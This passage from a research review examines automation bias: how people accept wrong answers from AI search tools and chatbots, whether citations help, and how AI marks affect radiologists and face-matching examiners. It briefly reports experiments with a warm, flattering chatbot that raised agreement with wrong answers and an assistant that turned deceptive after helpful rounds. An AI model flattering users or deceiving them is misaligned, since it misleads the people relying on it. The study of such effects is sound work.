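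So the theory that makes reliance reasonable also predicts that studies with planted errors understate how many natural errors users miss. The shopper is still right not to check if a mistake costs only £10. But they may miss the occasional expensive mistake if they have lost the habit of checking by then, as Møller and colleagues' participants may have after two rounds of good help.

How much the acceptance of wrong answers can rise depends on where it starts. In the car and film experiments, people accepted nearly every wrong answer, which left little room for an increase, since an 80% rate can grow by at most a quarter. But in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, readers who had the whole article accepted only about a quarter of the wrong answers. If those readers became less careful as errors became rare, their rate could rise up to fourfold. The low acceptance rates found in the laboratory,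 though encouraging, are therefore the least safe to generalise.

Acceptance also may not follow the error rate closely, because people can respond only to errors they notice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the right answers followed unreliable assistants at least as often as reliable ones. If search users learn equally little about which answers are right, their acceptance may depend on a tool's reputation and fluent writing, and might not change if the error rate fell from 10% to 3%. In that case, the laboratory rates could apply outside the laboratory after all, at least those from participants who got no feedback.

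### A field study that could settle the matter

Audits record what the tools say but not how people respond. Xu and colleagues say that they did not measure whether errors change what users believe or whether users look for corrections. They also describe a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing users' satisfaction. Researchers can evidently run controlled trials on real searching, but this one did not link each person's behaviour to whether a given overview was right.

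A trial of the rarity question would need to follow two groups of ordinary users for several weeks so that habits could form. One group would see a tool's answers unchanged, with perhaps 9% of them wrong. For the other group, the researchers would correct a random two-thirds of the errors before the answers appeared, leaving about 3% wrong. Removing errors is easier to defend than planting them, and choosing them at random would leave the same kinds of errors in both groups. The researchers would log any checking and, after a random sample of searches, ask users what they now believe and how sure they are. Experts would grade the tool's answers to those searches without seeing the users' responses.

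If both groups accepted wrong answers at the same rate, researchers could put laboratory rates into the formula with some confidence. If the group with fewer errors accepted them more often, part of the benefit of better tools would be lost because people checked less. To detect a rise in acceptance from 80% to 90%, the study would need about 200 wrong answers in each group, or roughly 2,200 graded searches in the first group and 6,700 in the second. In practice it would need more, because one person's searches tend to resemble each other. The hardest part would be correcting errors as people search, since the researchers would have to know the right answer before the user did. They could begin with questions that have a quick, authoritative answer, such as opening dates, product dimensions and polling hours.

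## Whether citations and web search correct the problem

Most AI search tools now attach links to their answers, and users can easily run an ordinary web search. Users are poor at spotting wrong answers by reading alone, but they would have less need to do so if they checked those answers through the links or a search.

A source corrects a wrong answer only if the user consults it, finds the right information there and believes it over the AI. Let *q* be the share of wrong answers that users check, *s* the chance that the source contains the right information, and *n* the chance that the user then notices the conflict and switches. Then:

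**share of wrong answers corrected = q × s × n**

The product *s × n* is the chance that a check finds the error, called *d* in the earlier rule about when checking is worthwhile. Suppose users check 10 of 100 wrong answers, the sources contain the right information for nine of them, and users act on it half the time. They would correct four or five errors. If they checked all 100 answers, they would correct 45, but only 25 if the sources contained the right information half the time. Links make checking easier, so users may check more answers (a higher *q*), but links don't guarantee that the sources contain the right information or that users act on it (a high *s* or *n*).

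### How often people open the sources

People rarely click on the sources that Google's AI Overviews cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked a panel of users, found that 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on a cited source. On pages without an overview, users clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. The researchers recorded only the first three sources in each overview, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

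Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether the overviews themselves reduce clicks. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension and used Google for two weeks early in 2026. The extension removed every overview for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the space. It changed nothing for another 396. (It sent the rest to Google's AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it.) More than 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

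When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on unpaid links to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected. Overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while those lower down made no difference. Overviews at the top therefore replace some visits to pages that might have contradicted them.

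Chatbot users open few sources too. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots. The students hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. The sample is tiny, but the students' task was to judge whether each answer was accurate, so they had more reason than most users to look. They often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even with Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored lowest for accuracy.

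In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Some participants received answers with one or five numbered citations and could hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

Participants checked far more in the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues. On each question, more than half of them visited at least one web page other than a chatbot or an AI summary. But only 1% of those pages came from links the chatbot supplied. Participants found nearly all of them on their own, which the Google button made easy. They also knew the researchers were logging their visits, which may have made them more diligent than usual.

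### What a missing click means

A user who clicks on nothing has not necessarily accepted the answer. The user may already know the answer is wrong, or may see a headline below that contradicts it, as Stephen Punwasi did when Google's overview denied Hulk Hogan's death. Some people judge an answer by the names of the cited websites. Others search again in different words, which *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* counts as continuing to search, not as a click. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that cursor movements may not capture what people look at.

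Many searches end without a click even when there is no AI answer to accept. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a click on an unpaid link to another website, compared with 54% when the extension hid the overview. The overviews therefore account for only 18 percentage points, and many of those users presumably got a correct answer and needed nothing more. But both groups searched about equally often, so there is no sign that people replaced the lost clicks with extra searches.

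Users who click a link may not be checking the answer, since people also open pages to buy something or to read more about an answer they already believe.

Low click rates limit how many errors the cited links can correct. Suppose 9% of overviews are wrong, as Oumi found for short factual questions, and users click on a cited source in 1% of overviews. Even if every click fell on a wrong overview and exposed the error, the links would correct only one error in nine. If the clicks fell at random, they would correct at most one in a hundred. Users who avoid the other errors must do so by relying on what they already know, reading the other results or searching again.

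### Who checks

Most of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked either every answer or none. The logs show that 82 visited an ordinary web page for all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so for only some. Yet when asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking selectively, for example when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said that they always checked. The comments and the logs don't cover exactly the same behaviour, since participants could also check with another chatbot. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys in which people say they check when it matters.

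Participants were not detectably more or less likely to visit a web page (p = 0.92), consult another AI tool (p = 0.59) or message the chatbot (p = 0.41) when its answer was wrong. The researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to give them a similar structure, and all of them had working links, so their appearance gave participants little reason to check. Participants were somewhat more likely to visit a web page when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this did not lead them to check wrong answers more than right ones.

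Trust was a much stronger predictor. In the researchers' model, each standard deviation increase in trust in chatbots was associated with about 93% lower odds of visiting a web page and about 2.7 times the odds of messaging the chatbot. When the most trusting participants followed up on an answer, they therefore tended to ask the chatbot that had produced it.

Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that people had before the study, but they measured it after the six questions. Participants who caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust as a result, which would produce the same pattern. The logs clearly show that people differ in how much they check, but not that trust is the cause.

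### What people find when they check

Whether the chatbot was right or wrong, participants who visited more web pages were no more accurate, and those who visited any page were no more accurate than those who visited none. The researchers suggest that seeing the chatbot's answer first shaped people's searches, so that they stopped at the first page that agreed with it.

The choice of questions is another possible explanation. The researchers looked for questions on which web sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the planted error. One question asked which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia and the planted error was Venezuela, which Wikipedia's list placed ahead of Colombia. Someone who checked had a good chance of finding the same mistake. In the formula, *s* was low even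 though *q* was fairly high.

Yazan and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion to use one AI tool to check another. People who generally used other AI tools were more accurate than people who didn't, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used them more than usual. When the chatbot was wrong, the link between using other AI tools and being right could easily have been due to chance. The extra tools may mostly have confirmed answers that were already right, or the people who used them may have been better at such questions anyway.

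Knowledge of AI may have helped people judge what they found. Participants who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "retrieval-augmented generation" did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Their odds of being right were about 50% higher for each standard deviation of extra knowledge.

Searching works better when the results contain the right answer. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans nine questions with AI answers. Three answers were true, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. For each question, one group saw only the AI answer, a second also saw three Google results, and a third had to search Google themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. In both search groups, about 91% of the results contained a correct answer. Participants rated the accuracy of each AI answer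 and their confidence in that rating, both out of 5.

| | Answers only | Supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy, true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Rated accuracy, minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Rated accuracy, major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in rating, true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence in rating, minor errors | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
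| Confidence in rating, major errors | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches lowered ratings of wrong answers about equally, but only people who searched for themselves gave true answers higher ratings. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI tool presents evidence for its own answer, but accept the same kind of evidence when they find it themselves.

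Even so, both search groups gave answers with minor errors an average rating of about 3.4, which is on the accurate side of the scale's midpoint. They did so even though they had a correct answer available about nine times in ten. So *n* can be low even when everyone checks and the sources are good. A wrong date or name in an otherwise sound answer is easy to miss because most of what the reader compares does match.

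Confidence was somewhat useful as a guide to accuracy. In all three groups, people were least sure of their ratings for minor errors, which were also the wrong answers they judged least accurately. Searching for themselves made people more confident, most clearly about true answers. The gap in confidence between true answers and minor errors was 0.38 points without search and 0.59 when people searched for themselves.

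The experiment probably overstates how much search helps in daily life. Nahar and colleagues told one group to search and showed another the search results, so neither group had to decide whether to check. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, which gave attentive participants good reason to be suspicious. People who had the search results also rated the AI lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among people who saw only the answers. Users may therefore like a company's product less if it helps them find errors.

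Searching online can even make people more likely to believe false news. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching raised the probability that people would rate false and misleading news articles as true by 18–22%. Search results that repeated the same error could plausibly explain both this effect and the failure of web pages to help with Yazan and colleagues' questions.

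### Doubting the right answers

Scepticism can also lead users to reject correct answers. After each question, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation of extra perceived difficulty multiplied the odds that a participant answered correctly by about 2.5. When the chatbot was right, the same increase multiplied those odds by about 0.2. Across all the questions, the net effect was a small drop in participants' accuracy, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. The drop would presumably be larger with a more accurate tool.

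Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already found a page that contradicted the chatbot. But their comments also show general distrust. While 19 people said they trusted chatbots by default, 31 said they distrusted them, including one who wrote that the chatbot's answers "were mostly wrong".

Participants' confidence in their final answers was a poor guide to which questions were hard. Average confidence was between 7.0 and 8.0 out of 10 on all six questions. Accuracy was by far the lowest on the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, yet average confidence on that question was 7.5, about the same as on the dolphin question. The correct answer was 2009, in France, and the planted error was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis.

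Differences in confidence between people were more informative. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation of extra confidence went with about 46% higher odds of being right and about 25% lower odds of agreeing with the chatbot. People who found the right answer despite the chatbot apparently had some sense that they were right. When the chatbot was right, confidence was not clearly linked to accuracy. Feeling familiar with the topic was less helpful, because it went with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right but lower accuracy when it was wrong. This is probably because plausible errors sound familiar too.

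### A friendly tone

In the same experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The first answers contained the same facts, because the warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's replies.

Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth pushes people slightly towards the AI's answer when their sources conflict. The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057), so warmth may simply make people more agreeable. Warmth had no clear effect on how much participants checked. It also did not clearly lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because each question had two other wrong options and people who rejected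 the planted error often chose one of those instead. Only seven participants mentioned the tone, and four of them viewed it negatively. The result needs repeating because it is one modest effect among many that the researchers tested.

### Links as a reason for trust

Links can affect people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, presented to some as AI search and to others as an ordinary search result. Participants rated it on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score out of 7.

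People trusted the AI version only 0.04 points less, and the difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test (p = 0.27). They were also 0.14 points less willing to share the AI version with a friend, and that difference remained significant under the same test.

Adding links to the AI version raised trust by 0.09 points. For seven of the queries, the researchers then replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken, invented or irrelevant one. This had no detectable effect on trust, and people whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust later answers less. This was a mild test, because only one link per answer was bad and people who didn't open it wouldn't have known.

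Google's own answer about government policy to fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links also raised trust in this answer, even though an attentive reader could have noticed the problem from the article's title alone.

Li and Aral also coloured some of the text to show how certain the system was, which lowered trust by 0.16 points. They conclude that such highlighting lowers trust whether the system is certain or not, but no participants saw only high-certainty highlights. Some answers had both green (high certainty) and orange (low certainty) highlights. Others had only orange, and trust in those was 0.34 points lower. If about half the answers were of each kind, the orange-only answers accounted for nearly all of the average fall. Orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting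 evidence online, so trusting those answers less may have been sensible.

Ding and colleagues gave some groups much worse citations, in which every link came from another participant's question and had nothing to do with the answer. Participants still trusted answers more with citations than without them, though they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, whereas Li and Aral found no difference between good and bad links. The studies' designs may explain this difference, because when all the links are irrelevant, a person who looks at one will find a bad one and may then doubt later answers too. About 42% of the participants with citations looked at least once.

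People who checked a citation gave the answer a lower trust rating. Ding and colleagues suggest that people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its source. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so the result doesn't show that checking lowered trust. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that random citations no longer raised trust once people saw where they led, although sceptical people would have given lower ratings anyway.

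Neither study measured whether links made people believe a false claim. Li and Aral also found only a tiny effect, so links alone probably don't persuade many people.

### When a source works as evidence

Sources help users judge accuracy if they widen the gap between how much people believe right answers and how much they believe wrong ones. Sources that raise belief in both equally make users more confident in their errors without helping them find any. The links in Li and Aral's experiment came close to this, since bad links increased trust as much as good ones did. The Google results in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues widened the gap. Without them, true answers scored 0.32 points higher than answers with minor errors. The difference was 0.62 points with supplied results and 0.74 when people did their own searches.

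Whether readers can catch an error by opening the cited page also depends on how the error arose. Opening the source was enough to expose Google's mistake about Yo-Yo Ma, but the source for the invented hot-dog championship contained the false claim itself, so opening it would only have made a reader more confident. A separate search is a better check for that kind of error, provided the false claim has not spread to other sites.

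In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, supplied results that participants could read without clicking helped them detect errors about as much as their own searches did. Source text placed beside an answer may therefore help more than a link to the same page, at least for people who are already trying to judge whether the answer is right.

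## Automation bias in visual search and image matching

In visual search and image matching, having the evidence on the screen protects people from accepting wrong AI results less than one might expect, although experience does help in most experiments. A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram can look at the marked spot, and a passport officer can compare the faces that a matching system has returned, while someone who doubts a written answer has to find a source. If people accept wrong answers mainly because checking takes effort, they should accept far fewer in these visual tasks, and trained professionals should accept the fewest.

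### False marks and missing marks

Most of these tools mark places in an image that may contain what the user is looking for. Radiologists call the older versions computer-aided detection, or CAD. The marks can cause two kinds of error.

If the system marks a harmless patch of tissue, the mark can draw the reader's attention to it. If the patch looks ambiguous, the reader may treat the mark as a reason for suspicion and report a tumour that isn't there.

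If the system leaves a real tumour unmarked, the reader may never look at it, because the reader looks first at the areas the system has marked, searches the rest of the image less thoroughly and stops sooner. The reader has no mark to doubt at the tumour, just as participants in the experiments by Colombatto and colleagues had nothing to doubt where steps were missing from the AI's plans.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) demonstrated the second error in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They tracked the eye movements of untrained people searching for a T among Ls. A simulated system marked three-quarters of the targets and a tenth of the other letters. In one experiment the marks improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed similar targets with the system off. People who saw the marks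 also looked at less of the image.

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) found both errors with more realistic pictures. The researchers pasted images of real masses, some cancerous and some benign, into normal mammograms and asked volunteers to find them. A red box served as the system's mark. When masses were rare and an image contained none, volunteers reported one 47% of the time if the image had a box and 32% if it didn't. They missed 3% of cancers inside a box, 16% in images with no box, and 24% when the box was elsewhere in the image.

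### Why people miss rare targets

Target prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, is very low in many professional searches. About 0.86% of the mammograms in British breast screening show a cancer, according to Kunar and colleagues, and few suitcases contain a weapon. Kunar and colleagues also describe a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, much like those in an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

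Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, which is rational up to a point. Let *π* be the prevalence, and let the evidence ratio be how many times likelier a given appearance is if the target is present than if it is absent. Reporting a target is the better bet when:

**evidence ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

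If a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally bad, the evidence ratio needed to justify an alarm would have to exceed 1 at a prevalence of 50%, 49 at 2%, and about 115 at 0.86%. A shape that justifies an alarm at 50% prevalence can be far too weak as evidence at 0.86%. Missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, however, which lowers these thresholds.

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, since "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer. Eye-tracking studies show that they miss most rare targets because they give up before looking at them. Making people slow down doesn't remove the effect.

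In the first experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 24 volunteers looked for one kind of cancer. They missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one and 10.2% when only 2% did, even though they could correct accidental responses. The second experiment added boxes. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

| | Cancers missed when half the images had one | Cancers missed when 2% had one |
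|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Weighting the right-hand column by how often each case occurred gives an overall miss rate of 11.5%, about the same as the 10.2% in the experiment without boxes. The boxes seem to have changed which cancers people missed without reducing the overall miss rate. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different volunteers, and the second group looked at five times as many images with rare cancers.

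It made sense for the volunteers to spend less effort on images without a box, because these were much less likely to contain a cancer. In the rare-cancer condition, 80 of the 1,250 images with a box contained one (6.4%), compared with 20 of the 3,750 without (0.5%). The same reasoning favours checking only doubtful answers, but it led the volunteers to miss a quarter of the cancers in the images without a box.

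Evidence from clinics is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancers into a screening service's normal work over six months. Readers missed more of these cancers than they did when cancers were common. Other clinical studies found that prevalence made little difference.

The prevalence effect lends some support to the earlier suggestion that people accept a larger share of AI errors when errors are rare, since an error by a reliable tool is a rare target. This support is only by analogy, because Kunar and colleagues changed how often cancers appeared but kept the proportion of misleading boxes the same.

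### Radiologists with a misleading AI

Volunteers who have just learned what a tumour looks like may rely on a tool more than professionals do, so *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

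| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but its accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong on 30% of the later cases. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* points out that the radiologists never read the images without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been harder, which would explain part of the fall.

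*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real product and found a more complicated result. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI marks. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it had falsely marked.

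On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. But the readers did better with AI on the cases with false marks, correctly clearing 21% of them in the first reading, without AI, and 39% in the second, with AI.

One possible reason is that the AI marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35% and one scoring 10%. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. A low score beside a spot that already looked worrying may have reassured the readers. Since the AI round always came second, they may also have changed their minds for other reasons.

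The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched less carefully when the AI had missed a cancer. They made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second on these cases, compared with 0.47 unaided. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) supports this idea. In one of its laboratory experiments, people who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign if the system had marked the wrong place, though the same laboratory has not always found this effect.

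*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) also found that very experienced readers resisted false marks. Nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30 among inexperienced readers and from 18 in 30 to 14 in 30 among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 19 in 30 among very experienced readers.

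Experts seem able to deal with a false mark because it directs them to a particular spot, which they know how to judge. Their knowledge is less useful if they don't examine the right spot because the AI left it unmarked. A suggested BI-RADS category, like those used by Dratsch and colleagues, rates the whole image and gives the reader nothing specific to inspect.

Habit may add to the problem. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice if a software update made it worse. Participants in the video experiment faced a drastic version of this change when their assistant turned deceptive after two helpful rounds.

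### Whether readers feel less sure

Few of these studies recorded confidence in each reading. Dratsch and colleagues asked for overall ratings. The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and their own ability two out of ten, so they had some reason to defer to the AI.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists in Romania assessed 223 breasts without AI, then reassessed them four weeks later with access to the AI's output and their own earlier ratings. They rated their confidence in each reading, giving a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 70.0% of the first readings and 81.3% of the second. Their exact agreement with a panel of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

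These totals limit how well confidence could have tracked accuracy. Even if the trainees had been highly confident in every reading that matched the experts', at least 33% of their high-confidence readings would have disagreed with the experts' before AI and at least 41% afterwards. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since about 90% of readings were within one category of the experts'. No group reread the images without AI, so the extra confidence may have come partly from seeing them again.

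The trainees' reasons suggest that the AI did contribute. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence but not the category. They attributed 83% of those changes to trusting the AI over their first judgement, and only 5.5% to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked.

Their initial doubts did affect how they used the tool. They changed the category in 27% of the readings they had rated 2 for confidence, compared with 3.6% of those they had rated 5. Of the 216 categories they changed, 131 moved closer to the experts' and 80 moved further away.

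In one study, by contrast, trainee radiologists' confidence in the AI fell sharply when it was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainees written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with a percentage labelled as the AI's estimate of cancer risk, and half of the estimates the trainees saw were wrong. The trainees recommended what to do next and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

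| Trainees | Right recommendation, AI right | Right recommendation, AI wrong | Median confidence in the AI's estimate, AI right | Median confidence in the AI's estimate, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The advanced trainees distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than the readers of chatbot explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Those readers' ratings were barely better than chance. The early-stage trainees were a little less sure of the wrong estimates, but the accuracy of their recommendations on malignant cases still fell from 92% with a right estimate to 48% with a wrong one.

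Wrong estimates were easy to recognize in this study. They differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the trainees read written descriptions of the findings, so they didn't have to spot them in an image. The trainees may also have rated the estimate after reaching their own conclusion, in which case a low rating would mean only that they disagreed with it. Even so, the study suggests that people can tell which answers to doubt if they know enough to work out their own.

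### Benefits of the marks

The narrowed attention that makes readers miss an unmarked cancer also helps them examine a marked one. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), twelve screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* gives the results for 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4. Their AUC, which measures how well their ratings separated women with cancer from women without it, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Reading time, the share of cancers they detected and the share of healthy women they cleared did not clearly change.

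Other studies also found benefits. With AI, the trainees in Cîrlig and colleagues' study identified 82.3% of the breasts experts considered suspicious enough for possible biopsy, up from 72.0%, with no increase in false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes another study, published in *Radiology* in the week after Taib and colleagues' results appeared there, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists' cancer detection rate.

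Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how many targets the system marks. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI marks, *g* the rise in the reader's detection rate for those cancers, and *l* the fall for the cancers it misses. AI raises overall detection when:

**m × g > (1 − m) × l**

If detection of unmarked cancers falls by 32 points, as Taib and colleagues found, a system that marks 90% of cancers must raise detection of the marked ones by at least 3.6 points to do more good than harm. But the AI had marked only 26 of the 40 cancers in their test, and at that rate the gain would have to be more than 17 points. Including so many cancers that the AI had missed let the researchers measure the harm precisely, but it also made the tool look worse than it would in a clinic. Planting errors in written answers has the same effect.

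However, the history of CAD shows that benefits found in the laboratory may not carry over to clinical practice. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, American regulators approved the first commercial system for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used CAD for about 74% of the mammograms they read in the United States. CAD had done well in early trials, but large studies of patient records found no significant improvement in accuracy. The review's likely explanation is that the systems produced one or two false marks per case. Because cancers were so rare, nearly every mark was false, and readers had good reason to start ignoring them.

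### Ranked lists of faces and fingerprints

A face-matching system returns a candidate list, and the user has to decide which face on it, if any, shows the person in the photograph. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this step in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adult faces and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. One of the researchers reported in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person picked the wrong face 40% of the time.

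Not all of these errors come from overreliance. Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without a computer. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), a study of how people check an automated match, reports that people get up to 20% of pairs wrong even when both photographs are of high quality. The software makes the task harder because it fills the list with the strangers who look most like the person in the photograph, and these resemblances get closer as the database grows.

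A list that may not contain the right person is especially hard to judge. The system returns its best candidates whether or not the person is in the database. An image search for a product or a plant works the same way. Even the best match on the list may be wrong, so the user has to judge whether it is good enough, and the other candidates don't help much with that.

For passport officers, the correct answer is nearly always "none of these". *Improving face identification with specialist teams* explains that officers at the Australian Passport Office check each list to make sure the applicant is not already in the database under another identity. Suppose one list in 100 contains a true match, and an officer finds 60% of the true matches and wrongly picks someone from 10% of the other lists. Out of 10,000 lists, the officer will report 60 real matches and 990 false ones, so 94% of the reports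 will be wrong. An officer who becomes more reluctant to report a match will report fewer false matches but, as in other searches for rare targets, will miss more real ones.

The order of a list also influences people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), a study of face matching, describes an earlier experiment with fingerprints by Dror and colleagues (2012). Dror's team inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists, each with 15 prints, into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. They were also more likely to declare a false match near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down.

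Displayed scores can have a similar effect on how people judge faces. In the 2025 study, participants acted as facial examiners and saw candidates with randomly assigned confidence scores. They rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the culprit. The score therefore changed how similar the faces seemed to them, which makes it harder to rely on users to check a score by looking at the picture. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports a related result, that when pairs of faces were already labelled, for example as "same" or "different", people judged them less accurately if the label was wrong.

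One remedy is to hide this information. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) describes a police fingerprint service that already keeps names off its candidate lists and is considering removing the scores and shuffling the prints, though its staff acknowledge that the idea needs more research. A real system's ranking is informative, unlike the randomised ones in these experiments, so hiding it may slow examiners down or make them miss matches that it would have brought to the top.

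### Graded marks and reading order

A box or an arrow looks the same whether the system's confidence is high or low. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search with Soft Highlighting* (2017), Kneusel and Mozer proposed graded highlighting for tasks such as searching satellite images. It makes parts of a picture stand out more when the system's confidence in them is higher, and people searched better with it than with boxes. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) also found that graded signals generally worked better than all-or-nothing marks, whether targets were common or rare. Their participants were not experts, and the images were artificial.

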